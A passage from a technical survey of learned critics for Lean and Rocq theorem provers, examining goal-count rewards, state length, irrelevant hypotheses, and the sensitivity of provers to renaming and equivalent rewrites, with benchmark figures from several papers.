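Training should reduce these inconsistencies. QEDCartographer's critic is trained to value a goal at 0.9 times the product of the values of the goals left by the best tactic. When the best tactic is to split a conjunction, this rule makes the estimated number of steps for the conjunction exactly one more than the total for its two halves. But the critic only learns the rule approximately, and its errors may be larger on unfamiliar statements.

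A system could also split all conjunctions before scoring, much as Quarry runs `repeat intro` before it computes its features. Both forms in the table would then get the same score. The system would need more rules for "if and only if", for set equalities and for conjunctions hidden inside definitions.

Scoring goals separately doesn't entirely remove the influence of the goal count. If a critic gives every trivial goal 0.95 instead of 1, the product for ten of them is about 0.60, the same as under rlCoP's rule. Overestimating each goal by half a step makes the sum for ten goals five steps too high. The longest-branch rule doesn't accumulate errors this way, but the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

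The longest-branch rule, however, ignores some real progress. In the running example, proving the left-hand goal leaves the longest branch at one tactic, so the value doesn't change. Adding goals doesn't change the value either, unless one of them becomes the longest branch. Under QEDCartographer's rule, every extra goal makes the value worse. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues point out that proving the goal can never improve the value by more than creating it worsened it, which removes one way of collecting reward repeatedly.

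### Rewards that count goals

Ji et al. and Rajaee et al. both use the goal count directly in a training reward. Their results show what happens when a policy learns from this surface feature, but they are not evidence about learned critics, because the reward formulas are hand-written rules applied to Lean's output.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained language models with 7 billion parameters to write complete Lean proofs and revise them after reading Lean's error messages. In an appendix, they add a reward for each tactic's effect on the number of goals:

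max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

Rajaee and colleagues' system, LeanListener, instead gives each valid tactic the reward

2 · ln(1 + e^((goals before − goals after)/2))

and gives 0 to any tactic that Lean rejects. Applied to the running example, the formulas give these values:

| Tactic | Goals before and after | Leanabell-Prover-V2 | LeanListener |
|---|---|---|---|
| `constructor` | 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
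| Prove the left-hand goal | 2 → 1 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| Prove the right-hand goal | 1 → 0 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Prove the whole theorem in one line | 1 → 0 | 1 | 1.95 |
| `clear h₃` (harmless) | 1 → 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| `clear h₂` (makes the theorem unprovable) | 1 → 1 | 0 | 1.39 |

Leanabell-Prover-V2's formula treats the useful split and the deletion of a hypothesis alike, while LeanListener's rewards the split less than the deletion, which ruins the proof. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues warn of a similar problem with rewards for simpler goals: a policy might learn to run only `exfalso`, which replaces the target with False. That tactic also leaves the number of open goals unchanged, so LeanListener's formula would again give 1.39.

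Leanabell-Prover-V2 adds its goal-count reward only to successful proofs, so a policy gains no reward from such steps unless it completes the proof. This makes the reward safer but less useful, because it can only favour some finished proofs over others and doesn't help on theorems that the policy never proves.

The formula scores a single tactic, and the paper doesn't explain how to combine the scores for a whole proof, so it is unclear which proofs the formula favours. In the running example, the three-tactic proof scores 1.5 if the tactic scores are added and 0.5 if they are averaged, while the one-line proof scores 1 either way.

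Ji and colleagues tested this reward and two others, each added separately to the reward for success or failure. One concerns the number of tactics in the proof, and the other favours powerful automatic tactics such as `linarith`. The figures are the share of miniF2F test problems solved with 32 attempts each:

| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
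| With number of tactics | 69.2% |
| With level of automation | 68.0% |
| With change in goal count | 67.2% |

The goal-count reward did worst of the four. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the reward based on success or failure alone, but that is only about three problems out of 244 and could easily be chance. The result is no evidence that the goal-count reward helps, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

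LeanListener assigns a reward after every tactic, whether or not a proof follows. Rajaee and colleagues started with ReProver and trained it on states from human-written proofs. At each state, the model proposes eight tactics, and the training program adds the tactic from the human proof if it isn't among them. Lean runs each tactic, and training makes it more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

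Whether training encourages `constructor` therefore depends on the other tactics in its group. Suppose the policy proposes `constructor` and seven others, each of which Lean either rejects or accepts with no change in the goal count. If Lean accepts four of the seven, the average reward is 0.81, so training will encourage `constructor`, which earns 0.95. If Lean accepts five, the average is 0.98 and training will discourage it. Before training, only about 41% of ReProver's proposals were valid, so in a typical group the reward would mainly favour valid tactics over invalid ones.

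The results fit this calculation. The share of valid proposals rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, and the share of states with no valid proposal fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. The share of theorems proved rose only slightly, from 52.76% to 53.21% on a random selection from LeanDojo, a benchmark built from Mathlib, and from 40.86% to 41.11% on a harder selection. LeanListener also needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems, and its proofs were generally shorter.

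It's hard to tell how much the goal count contributed to LeanListener's better result. Rajaee and colleagues also trained versions that learned only whether a tactic was valid, and the best of these proved 50.90% of the theorems in the random selection, fewer than ReProver did before training. They credit the difference between these versions and LeanListener to LeanListener's more detailed reward. But the validity-only versions also used a different training method, which learns from pairs of tactics, and Rajaee and colleagues suspect that it picked up an accidental link between a tactic's length and its validity. A fairer test would keep LeanListener's training method and remove only the goal count.

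LeanListener failed on only one of the theorems that ReProver had proved in one step, but it failed on more of those that had taken ReProver several steps. Rajaee and colleagues suggest that training that looks more than one step ahead could improve this. The pattern could come from a reward that undervalues splitting goals, but it could also come from longer proofs having more opportunities to go wrong.

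## Is a shorter tactic state easier to prove?

A tactic can change how much text Lean prints without changing the number of goals. The target can get shorter while the context above it gets longer, or the reverse. In the opening state of the running example, the target is 21 characters long and the whole state is 74, not counting line breaks, so most of a critic's input is context. GamePad's simple classifier and Quarry's difficulty model receive the two sizes as separate inputs, while a critic like LeanProgress receives a single string and has to learn to distinguish the target from the context.

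### Shortening one state in several ways

The tactic `set p := x * y with hp` introduces p as an abbreviation for x·y. According to Mathlib's documentation, `set` replaces the term with the abbreviation wherever it can, and the optional `with hp` adds an equation between the two:

```
x y : ℝ
h₀ : 0 ≤ x
h₁ : 0 ≤ y
h₂ : x + y = 2
h₃ : x ≤ 7
p : ℝ := x * y
hp : p = x * y
⊢ 0 ≤ p ∧ p ≤ 1
```

The target drops from 21 characters to 13, but the context gains two lines. The edit is reversible, because substituting x * y for p restores the old state.

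The tactic `generalize x * y = p` produces the same target, but here p is a new variable and the state doesn't record that it stood for `x * y`. The edit is lossy, and the new state has no proof because the prover would have to show that every real number lies between 0 and 1. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference* also describes `generalize hp : x * y = p`, which keeps the equation and is reversible.

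`clear` deletes part of the context without changing the target. Its one safeguard, noted in Lean's documentation, is that a prover can't erase an item while other items depend on it. Lean therefore rejects `clear x` as long as h₀ mentions x. But no other line mentions h₂, so Lean allows `clear h₂` even though the proof needs that hypothesis.

`exfalso` replaces the target with False, which is five characters long. To prove False, the prover has to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. The hypotheses in the running example don't contradict each other, since x = 1 and y = 1 satisfy them all, so this edit is lossy too. A related tactic, `false_or_by_contra`, also leaves the target False but first adds the negation of the old target as a hypothesis. That keeps the information, and the state stays provable.

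| Edit to the opening state | Characters in target | Characters in whole state | Kind of edit | Still provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 74 | – | Yes |
| `set p := x * y with hp` | 13 | 94 | Reversible | Yes |
| `false_or_by_contra` | 5 | about 87 | Reversible | Yes |
| `generalize hp : x * y = p` | 13 | 85 | Reversible | Yes |
| `generalize x * y = p` | 13 | 71 | Lossy | No |
| `clear h₃` | 21 | 64 | Reversible | Yes |
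| `clear h₂` | 21 | 60 | Lossy | No |
| `exfalso` | 5 | 58 | Lossy | No |

The three edits that lengthen the state all keep it provable, while three of the four that shorten it make it unprovable. This pattern isn't evidence about typical states, because none of these edits makes real mathematical progress. It arises because an edit that shortens the target without making progress must either move the removed information into the context or lose it. A critic that scored states mainly by their target would give the two versions of `generalize` the same score, and one that scored them mainly by total length would give the unprovable version the higher score.

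Lossy edits can be useful. If the target were x·y + 1 > x·y, replacing x·y with an arbitrary p would leave p + 1 > p, which is shorter, still true and probably easier for automation. `exfalso` is the right move when the hypotheses contradict each other. Changing the superfluous assumption from x ≤ 7 to x ≤ −1 would alter only one digit and add a minus sign in the printout, but the assumption would then contradict 0 ≤ x, and the arithmetic tactic `linarith` could finish the proof immediately after `exfalso`.

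Training a critic only on successful proofs doesn't teach it to tell these two cases apart. If a state on a successful path has the target False, its hypotheses must be contradictory, because the proof succeeded. The target False is therefore always provable in this data, so the critic can fit the data without checking the hypotheses for a contradiction.

Useful steps can also make the target longer. An example in Rocq's *detailed tactic examples* starts with the target P n m and a hypothesis about S n (that is, n + 1). The prover replaces S n in the hypothesis with a new variable, and the target becomes "if that variable equals S n, then P n m". The equality keeps the connection to S n, and unlike the original goal, the longer one is almost ready for induction.

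A reversible edit guarantees only that a proof still exists. Finding it may take more or less work. Mathlib's documentation gives an example in which `linarith` can't prove `id x ≥ x`, although `id x` is `x` by definition, because the tactic treats the two as unrelated quantities. An abbreviation made with `set` could cause the same problem. The equation `hp` helps because `linarith` can use it like any other hypothesis, so the longer state with `hp` may be easier for this tactic than the shorter one without it.

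### What Lean's printer leaves out

Lean's printer also shortens some states when no tactic has run. By default, it replaces most proofs and deeply nested terms with ⋯, and the default depth limit is 50, according to *Reading Proof States* in The Lean Language Reference. Two different states may therefore look identical to a critic that receives only the default printout.

"Deep" here describes how operations are nested in a term, which has little to do with mathematical difficulty. Massot (2024), in *Deep terms ellipses*, objected that a mathematician sees all the letters in a + b + c + d at the same depth. Lean reads the sum as ((a + b) + c) + d, which puts a and b inside three additions, so a long but simple sum can count as deep. Mario Carneiro replied in the same discussion that the depth limit is probably there to save time and memory, and that a sum of 10,000 terms would cause problems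 however a mathematician counted its depth.

The settings have also changed. In that discussion, from March 2024, another participant said that Lean printed deep terms by default, but according to the current manual, it does not. A critic trained on one version's output could therefore receive different text for the same state in another version.

Lean has a separate setting for displaying abbreviations. In a discussion begun by Goens (2024), *TryThis uses the '⋯' token from elided proofs*, the developer Kyle Miller explained that Lean should show the value of a local definition while someone is working with tactics and hide it elsewhere. A user, Jason Reed, found that Lean instead printed ⋯ in place of the value after the tactic `use`, then showed the value again after a later `let`. Miller said this was a known problem with how some tactics create goals. If it happened to the state produced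 by `set`, the line for p would read `p : ℝ := ⋯`, and only hp would still show what p meant.

Hidden text could also make a search discard a real step if the search drops repeated printouts, as Reaper-1's does. Under the default printer settings, a rewrite that changes only text behind an ellipsis leaves the printout unchanged, so the step would look like a repetition. Competition problems rarely contain terms large enough for the printer to shorten, so this probably matters more for proofs about programs.

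### The best case for length

*MPS-Prover* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that length is a useful guide. It describes a Lean prover from Tencent with 7 billion parameters, whose search combines a learned critic with three hand-written rules, one of which picks the shortest state.

Liang and colleagues added the rules because they think learned critics are biased. Their own critic predicts the distance to a finished proof, using the coarse-to-fine method from HunyuanProver. They trace the bias to "safe" tactics such as `have`, `aesop` and `simp_all`, which are so common in the training proofs that the critic overrates them. As a result, the search can get stuck trying similar tactics. They also describe the critic steering the search into unprovable states, for example after a misapplied proof by contradiction. In another example, a tactic simplifies away conditions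 the proof needs, which this report would call a lossy edit.

The search keeps up to four states at a time. For each one, the policy proposes eight tactics, which gives up to 32 candidates for the next round. The critic picks the candidate with the smallest predicted distance, and each rule picks one more:

- The tactic rule uses scores that Liang and colleagues assigned by hand. Tactics that restructure the problem, such as `induction` and `contrapose`, score high, and local simplifiers such as `norm_num` score low.
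- The case-split rule picks the state whose printout contains the word "case" least often.
- The shortest-state rule picks the shortest printout, counting the hypotheses as well as the target.

If two of them pick the same candidate, the search keeps it once.

If the candidates were the edits in the table above, the shortest-state rule would pick the state after `exfalso`, which has no proof. Its descendants might well be the shortest candidates in the next round too, so the rule could stay on an unprovable branch for a long time. This would waste one of the four places, but the critic could still use its own place to keep the state after `constructor`.

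To test each part, Liang and colleagues replaced it with random choice and reran the search on the 244 test problems of miniF2F with the same budget:

| Version of the search | Problems solved, of 244 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 177 |
| Random choice instead of tactic scores | 174 |
| Random choice instead of fewest case splits | 173 |
| Random choice instead of shortest state | 172 |
| Random choice instead of the learned critic | 164 |

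The shortest-state rule has an effect of five problems, the largest of the three rules by only one or two. Liang and colleagues give one count for each version, with no error bars, and don't say whether they repeated the runs. Even if the two searches differed on only those five problems, all five would go the same way by chance one time in sixteen. The loss of 13 problems without the critic is harder to put down to chance.

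The full system solves 171 problems when it gets 16 attempts at each problem instead of 64. Removing the shortest-state rule therefore reduces the number of problems solved by about as much as removing three quarters of the attempts. This comparison makes the rule's effect look large mostly because the extra attempts solve few new problems.

If the five-problem difference is real, it suggests that length carries some information about which states are promising, because random choice would also have added variety to the search. It would also suggest that this critic doesn't simply select the shortest state. If it did, the critic and the rule would usually select the same state, and the rule would contribute little.

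It makes sense that length works in this setting, because the candidate tactics come from a policy trained on successful proofs, which probably seldom proposes clearing a hypothesis the proof needs. Among plausible tactics, the one that leaves the shortest state has often closed a goal or made a real simplification.

The result may not carry over to provers that rely on intermediate lemmas, however. A proved lemma adds a line to the context, so the shortest-state rule disfavors proving one. Liang and colleagues say that a stepwise prover like their MPS-Prover can't easily state a new lemma, prove it and then return to the main proof. MPS-Prover seldom takes such steps, so the rule does less harm there than it would in a prover that builds its proofs out of lemmas.

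### Are unused hypotheses clutter?

A critic that raises its score when an unused hypothesis disappears may be partly right, because extra hypotheses can make a proof harder to find.

The clearest case is `nlinarith`, the tactic that finishes the running example. According to Mathlib's documentation, it adds a new fact about the product of every pair of comparisons among the hypotheses, then looks for a contradiction among all the facts. The four hypotheses of the running example form six pairs, and removing x ≤ 7 leaves three. Adding forty more inequalities like x ≤ 7 to the original four would make 946 pairs. Provers usually have a time limit for each tactic (60 seconds in MPS-Prover), so clearing the extra hypotheses could let `nlinarith` succeed where it would otherwise time out.

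The plainer tactic `linarith` doesn't multiply hypotheses, but it too uses all the suitable ones by default. Nowak (2025), a Lean user with hundreds of cases to check, called this painfully slow and wanted to speed it up by limiting `linarith` to the relevant hypotheses. Both tactics allow this. For example, `nlinarith only [h₂, sq_nonneg (x - y)]` uses only the listed facts, so the policy can avoid the clutter without deleting anything, but it has to select the hypotheses that matter. Mathlib's `linarith?` lists the hypotheses a proof needed, but only after it has found a proof.

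Some added hypotheses are what the automation needs. *FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark for Lean theorem provers, found that provers rely too heavily on `linarith` and `nlinarith`, often calling `nlinarith` without the intermediate steps that would let it succeed. In the running example, a prover could first store the fact (x − y)² ≥ 0 as a hypothesis. This makes the state longer but gives `nlinarith` the same fact that the one-line proof supplied as a hint. *FormalMATH* also reports that provers often add redundant hypotheses, which make up 18% to 36% of error patterns depending on the prover, so a critic can't treat every new hypothesis as progress either.

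### Do irrelevant facts distract language models?

Language models could suffer from clutter for a different reason: they may try to use it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on word problems in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* A program generated each problem from a network of quantities, so the researchers knew exactly which quantities the solution needed and could add distractors without changing it. For example, a problem might ask for the number of meat markets on one campus and also mention the supermarkets on another.

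The experiment covered six models, with 100 problems for each condition. On problems that needed five steps of reasoning, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy counts a solution only if every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the model has already defined. Final-answer accuracy fell less, but step accuracy is arguably closer to formal proof, because Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong.

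Distractors did more harm on problems that took more reasoning steps. Yang and colleagues summarise this with a power law in which Grok-3-Beta's error rate grows with the number of distractors to the power 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The 0.49 exponent doesn't match their own figures well. It implies that the error rate would nearly quadruple between one distractor and fifteen, but it rose only from 57% to 81%.

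Training on problems with many distractors made models more robust. Search guided by a process reward model also made them more robust, improving results by up to 6.29% on problems unlike those in training. A process reward model scores partial solutions much as a proof-progress critic scores partial proofs. A learned scorer can therefore help a model ignore distractors, at least when its training rewards staying on the relevant path.

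These models are no longer current, but *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the same problem in newer reasoning models. Distractors that resembled the question hurt performance more and led the models to write longer chains of reasoning. The length of the distractors didn't explain the longer reasoning. If the same holds for provers, an unused hypothesis such as x * y ≤ 3 would be more distracting than x ≤ 7 because it looks more like the target, a resemblance that character and hypothesis counts don't measure.

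A test on logic puzzles points the same way. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o solved 50.0% of the hard puzzles with distractions and 57.4% without them. Removing distractions made almost no difference on the easy puzzles (94.2% and 94.4%). Putting the remaining premises in the order of the argument raised the hard score to 62.4%. This reordering is reversible and loses no information, but it added 5.0 points, compared with 7.4 from removing the distractions.

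The evidence from inside proof assistants is thinner:

- *miniCTX* (2024) gave GPT-4o both the preceding Lean code and a set of retrieved premises. Its proofs succeeded more often when the premises were a smaller share of the text. But the premises were in the prompt and not in the tactic state, and theorems that call for long premises may simply be harder.
- *DRIFT* (2025) studied models that translate mathematics into Lean statements, which is a different task from proving them. Removing the extra context made the statements more likely to be valid Lean but less likely to be logically correct.
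- *TheoremBench* (2026) comes closest to the right design. It compares Lean provers on plain theorems and on versions that list earlier results as explicit hypotheses. But it adds results that are relevant to the proof, so it tests whether useful hypotheses help and not whether useless ones do harm.

None of the three adds irrelevant hypotheses to a tactic state and measures the effect on a prover or a critic. Such hypotheses plausibly distract provers, given the results on word problems and logic puzzles, but the size of the effect is unknown.

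### What clearing a hypothesis should do to the score

How a critic should respond to a deleted hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis was for and on what the critic predicts. After `clear h₃` in the running example, a critic that predicts the number of remaining tactics should leave its estimate at three. A critic that predicts the chance that a particular policy will succeed might be right to raise its score, if that policy tends to waste attempts on x ≤ 7. If the context held forty useless inequalities, a higher score after clearing them could reflect a large and real improvement, because `nlinarith` might now finish in time.

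After `clear h₂`, either kind of critic should give the state its worst possible score. To do so, it must detect that the removed hypothesis, x + y = 2, was the only one that put an upper limit on y.

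## Do names and notation change the judgement?

Clearing a hypothesis changes what a prover has to work with. Renaming a variable, switching to an equivalent notation or reordering the hypotheses doesn't, but each of these edits changes the text that a critic reads. They are all reversible, and in the running example the proof still takes three tactics after any of them:

| Edit | Example | What changes in the proof |
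|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | x and y become a and b | The hint becomes (a − b)² ≥ 0 |
| Rename hypotheses | `h₀` and `h₁` become `hx` and `hy` | `exact mul_nonneg hx hy` |
| Swap notation | `0 ≤ x` becomes `x ≥ 0` | Nothing |
| Reorder hypotheses | `h₃` moves above `h₂` | Nothing |
| Reorder a product | `x * y` becomes `y * x` in the target | `exact mul_nonneg h₁ h₀` |

Lean's kernel ignores local names, so it treats a goal with renamed hypotheses as the same goal. Lean also defines x ≥ 0 as 0 ≤ x, so the old proof still works after that swap. But reordering a sum or product creates a different term. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with n + 1 and 1 + n, where Lean accepts a short proof for one version and rejects it for the other. A critic that counts tactics may therefore be right to change its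 estimate slightly after a reordering, because the prover may need an extra tactic to restore the form a lemma requires.

Some very small changes to a name change the meaning of the statement, so they aren't surface edits. For example, x − y + y = x is always true for real numbers, but for natural numbers it is false whenever y is larger than x, because Lean rounds negative differences up to 0. The two printouts can differ by a single character, ℝ or ℕ.

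### Why would a familiar form score higher?

Names and notation can affect a critic's judgement partly because they can indicate how far along a proof is. When a Lean user proves an intermediate fact with `have` and doesn't name it, Lean calls it `this`. A state that contains `this` has therefore usually been through at least one tactic, and a critic trained on finished proofs could learn to treat the name as a sign of progress. But `have : x ≤ 7 := h₃` also adds a hypothesis called `this`, even though it only repeats `h₃`. Similarly, Mathlib states `mul_nonneg` with the conclusion `0 ≤ a * b`, so goals in that form may often be one tactic from the end in the training proofs, while goals written as `x * y ≥ 0` may be rarer.

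The other reason is that language models learn by predicting text and handle familiar text better. This alone wouldn't raise a critic's score, since an unfamiliar form could push its estimate in either direction. But the critic's training labels often come from searches by a language-model prover. If that prover succeeds more often on familiar forms, the critic can learn that familiarity predicts success. In Reaper-1, the same network writes the tactics and estimates the remaining work, so both outputs could easily be biased toward the same forms.

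No one seems to have measured how names or notation affect a proof-progress critic's judgement, but there is good evidence that provers are sensitive to how a theorem is written.

### The same theorems, rewritten

Olejniczak and colleagues built a benchmark called miniF2F-rw from the 488 problems of miniF2F, which are split evenly between validation and test sets. For each problem, they asked GPT-5.4 for 5 to 15 equivalent statements. Some changes were simple, such as turning a = b into b = a or x² into x·x, and others were less obvious, such as restating divisibility as a congruence. They then asked GPT-5.4 to rename the variables and hypotheses in 20% of the rewrites.

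This produced more than 7,500 statements. The researchers removed by hand any that were needlessly complicated (for example, by writing 1 as the factorial of 0) or that made the problem easier. For the rest, they required Lean proofs that the rewrite and the original imply each other.

Such a requirement could be trivial to meet, because any two theorems imply each other. One can prove the second and ignore the first. The certificates avoid this by comparing the statements piece by piece. To show that the rewrite implies the original, they contain proofs of each rewritten hypothesis from the original hypotheses, and a proof of the original target from the rewritten one. In one example, the original theorem defines S as the set of positive whole numbers x with x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and its target is that the size of S equals 2. The rewrite changes the inequality to (x + 2)² < 20 and the target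 to 2 equals the size of S.

The researchers tried a fixed list of simplification tactics on each piece, then gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters, up to eight attempts at whatever remained. They also repaired some failures by hand. 5,726 statements passed. The benchmark may therefore leave out some of the rewrites that provers find hardest, because their equivalence is the hardest to prove.

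The property under test is success invariance. A prover has it if its chance of proving a theorem is the same for every equivalent way of stating that theorem. The main experiment used three provers that read a statement and write a whole proof in one pass. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with eight attempts per problem:

| Prover | Split | Original | One random rewrite | Eight certified rewrites | Original and seven new rewrites |
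|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Validation | 57.7 | 51.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Test | 51.7 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Validation | 58.6 | 53.9 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Test | 52.9 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Validation | 78.4 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Test | 61.7 | 59.7 | 64.0 | 62.6 |

All three provers did worse on a random rewrite than on the original. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 fell from 78.4% to 71.1% on the validation split (about 18 problems), but only from 61.7% to 59.7% on the test split (about five problems). Scores on random rewrites vary by roughly one percentage point depending on which rewrites are used, so the fall on the test split is small but probably real.

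Olejniczak and colleagues take the larger drop on the validation split as evidence that the prover depends on surface structures encountered during model selection. If they are right, the test split is the better guide to performance on new theorems. The Goedel provers dropped by 4.3 and 3.4 points on the test split, so DeepSeek-Prover-V2's two-point drop isn't typical.

Differences on individual theorems can be much larger than these averages. In some examples, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original but proved a rewrite in 8, or even all, of its 16 attempts. The researchers picked these examples because they are striking, but the examples show that the original isn't always easier to prove. The paper doesn't report renaming separately from the other changes, so it's unclear how much of the fall comes from names alone.

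The researchers also tested provers that reason informally before writing the proof, and concluded that reasoning makes the falls less severe. The results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only partly support this. With eight attempts, reasoning cut the fall on the validation split from 7.3 points to 2.2, but the fall on the test split was 2.5 points with reasoning and 2.0 without it. Reasoning may have made the prover less dependent on familiar problems without making it less sensitive to wording in general.

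### Spreading the attempts

The last two columns of the table show results when the eight attempts are divided among different forms of a theorem. To see why this helps, suppose a prover succeeds on half its attempts at one form and never on another. If it makes all eight attempts on a form chosen at random, it finds a proof about 50% of the time, because half the time it picks the form it never proves. If it makes four attempts on each form, it finds a proof about 94% of the time.

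In the experiment, trying each of eight certified rewrites once recovered at least half of the loss for every prover on both splits. On the test split, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored higher with this method than it had on the originals.

The certified rewrites took a lot of preparation, so the researchers also tried generating rewrites during the run. Their program applies Mathlib lemmas that state an unconditional equality or "if and only if", so each change is reversible. It then adds seven of the resulting statements to the original. This worked less consistently. Goedel-Prover-DPO solved 49.1% of the test problems this way, slightly fewer than with a single random rewrite.

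The method helped most on a set of inequality problems that other researchers had already transformed to make them less familiar. With 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score there rose from 37.3% to 45.5%. On the original versions of the problems, it fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. Spreading attempts seems to help most when the prover starts with an unfavourable form of the problem, and may slightly lower the score when it starts with a good one.

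### Surprise as a stand-in for provability

The program needs a way to choose seven rewrites from a larger pool. Measuring the prover's success rate on each one would take many proof attempts, so Olejniczak and colleagues use a cheaper score, which they call theorem surprise. The prover reads a statement as a series of tokens, or short pieces of text, and assigns each token a probability given the instructions and the tokens before it. For a statement T with l tokens, the score is

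ThSur(T) = −(1/l) · Σ log p(token i, given the instructions and tokens 1 to i − 1)

The surprise is 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 2.30 if the probability is 1/10. The program keeps the seven statements with the lowest surprise, on the assumption that provers do better on text that resembles their training data.

This estimates provability from familiarity alone. The assumption is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because every version of the program ranks its rewrites by surprise and none picks seven at random for comparison.

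Ranking by familiarity is fairly safe here because all the candidates are equivalent to the original. But a critic has to compare states that aren't equivalent, and there the same score could badly mislead it. After `clear h₂`, the running example no longer has a proof, but its text is still ordinary, so a prover might score it as no more surprising than before. Surprise is also an average over tokens, so predictable padding can lower it. Adding the hypotheses x ≤ 8, x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and so on would probably make the running example less surprising without helping to prove it.

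### Larger reformulations

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested more substantial changes. Experts reformulated 30 of the benchmark's 321 undergraduate and graduate problems to look very different while needing the same mathematical ideas. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of three points in the plane form a certain triangle. The reformulated version is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing those points.

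For each of 14 systems, the researchers counted the problems it solved in only one of the two versions. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six only in the original version and none only in the transformed version. For DeepSeek-R1 the counts were four and none, for GPT-5.4 two and one, and for six other systems four and two. Eleven systems solved more of the original problems, and the other three solved equally many in both versions.

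The direction is consistent, but the evidence is weak. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are small. Even a result of six to none would occur by chance one time in 32 if neither version were easier, and testing 14 systems gives many chances for such a result. The 11 systems also aren't independent confirmations, because they all attempted the same 30 problems and some are versions of the same model.

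These transformations may also change how much work the proof takes. In the triangle example, a prover has to connect the definition of the smallest convex set with weighted averages, either by finding a library lemma or by proving the connection. A lower score on the transformed version could reflect that extra step. The rewrites in miniF2F-rw are closer to pure changes of notation, so they are better evidence about surface features.

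### From provers to critics

Both benchmarks test provers on whole theorem statements, and neither tests critics or uses states from the middle of a proof. A critic also reads somewhat more standardised text, because Lean parses the statement and prints it again without the theorem's name or redundant brackets. Olejniczak and colleagues point out that if two statements produce the same initial tactic state, a prover that works only from states will treat them alike. The same is true of a critic. But renamed hypotheses, or x·x in place of x², still appear in the printed state, so reading states doesn't protect a critic from most of the edits in this section.

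As with clearing a hypothesis, the right response depends on what the critic predicts. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves a theorem in none of 64 attempts at the original and all 16 attempts at a rewrite, a critic that predicts this prover's chance of success should score the original near 0 and the rewrite near 1. Giving both 0.5 would be consistent but wrong in each case. A critic meant to measure how much mathematics remains should give them nearly the same score. Equivalent rewrites can therefore test a critic only if its scores are judged against what it was trained to predict.

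A critic that correctly tracks a prover's preferences may also become outdated when further training changes those preferences, much as rlCoP's older value predictor did worse with the final policy.

### What names are good for

Names can mislead a critic, but Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues (2022) argue in *Passport* that people usually choose names in formal proofs to convey meaning. A list's first element is usually called `hd` and the rest `tl`. Rocq's library calls addition of natural numbers `plus` and addition of real numbers `Rplus`, so a model that detects the shared word can reuse a proof about one for the other. Where a definition is stored can also help. Rocq keeps "and", "or" and "not" in a module called `Logic`, so a target full of names from that module is a good candidate for `intuition`, a tactic that handles logical connectives.

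Passport adds such information to existing models that predict the next tactic, so it's a prover and not a critic. The earlier models ignored individual names, partly because the developers of one of them worried that uninformative names like `x` would make it worse. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained on 97 Rocq projects and tested on 10,782 theorems from 26 others. They measured how many more theorems the prover could prove with each type of name:

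| Names added to the model | Increase in theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Local variables | 0.5% |
| Constructors (the basic ways to build an object of some type) | 8% |
| Global definitions | 16% |
| All three | 33% |

The gain from local variables alone is about five theorems. When the researchers trained one model 20 times with identical code and data, the results differed by up to 38 theorems, so this gain could easily be noise. Local names may be more useful in combination, since the gain from all three types is larger than the sum of the separate gains. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues think testing local names alone understates their value.

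This pattern somewhat limits how much a prover can mislead a critic by renaming things. The most informative names belong to library definitions, which a prover can't rename in the middle of a proof, although it can hide them behind an abbreviation. It can freely change local names, but those carried little information by themselves.

### Scoring without names

Some provers do well with no names at all. One example is *ENIGMA Anonymous* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2020), which uses E, an automatic prover for first-order logic. E adds the negation of the theorem to the axioms and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It produces too many consequences to explore them all, so a learned model scores each one by how likely it is to be useful. The model scores single statements rather than tactic states, but its scores guide a proof search in much the same way as a critic's.

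One version of the model replaces every symbol with its type and number of arguments. In an example from the survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024), `plus` becomes `f2`, a function with two arguments. Another version turns the statements into a graph in which each symbol has its own node but no name. With either version, E carries out the same search and finds the same proof if someone consistently renames all the symbols in a problem.

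E had ten seconds for each of 57,880 problems from the Mizar library of formal mathematics. It solved 14,966 without learning and, after three rounds of training, 24,347 with the first version and 23,262 with the graph version. Jakubův and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to that of the best methods that use names.

The first version achieves this even though it can't distinguish addition from multiplication, since both become `f2`. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* calls its performance surprisingly good and says that merging symbols also usefully shrinks the training data. *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022) applies the same method to problems from Isabelle and also drops the types of variables, because their names would all merge anyway.

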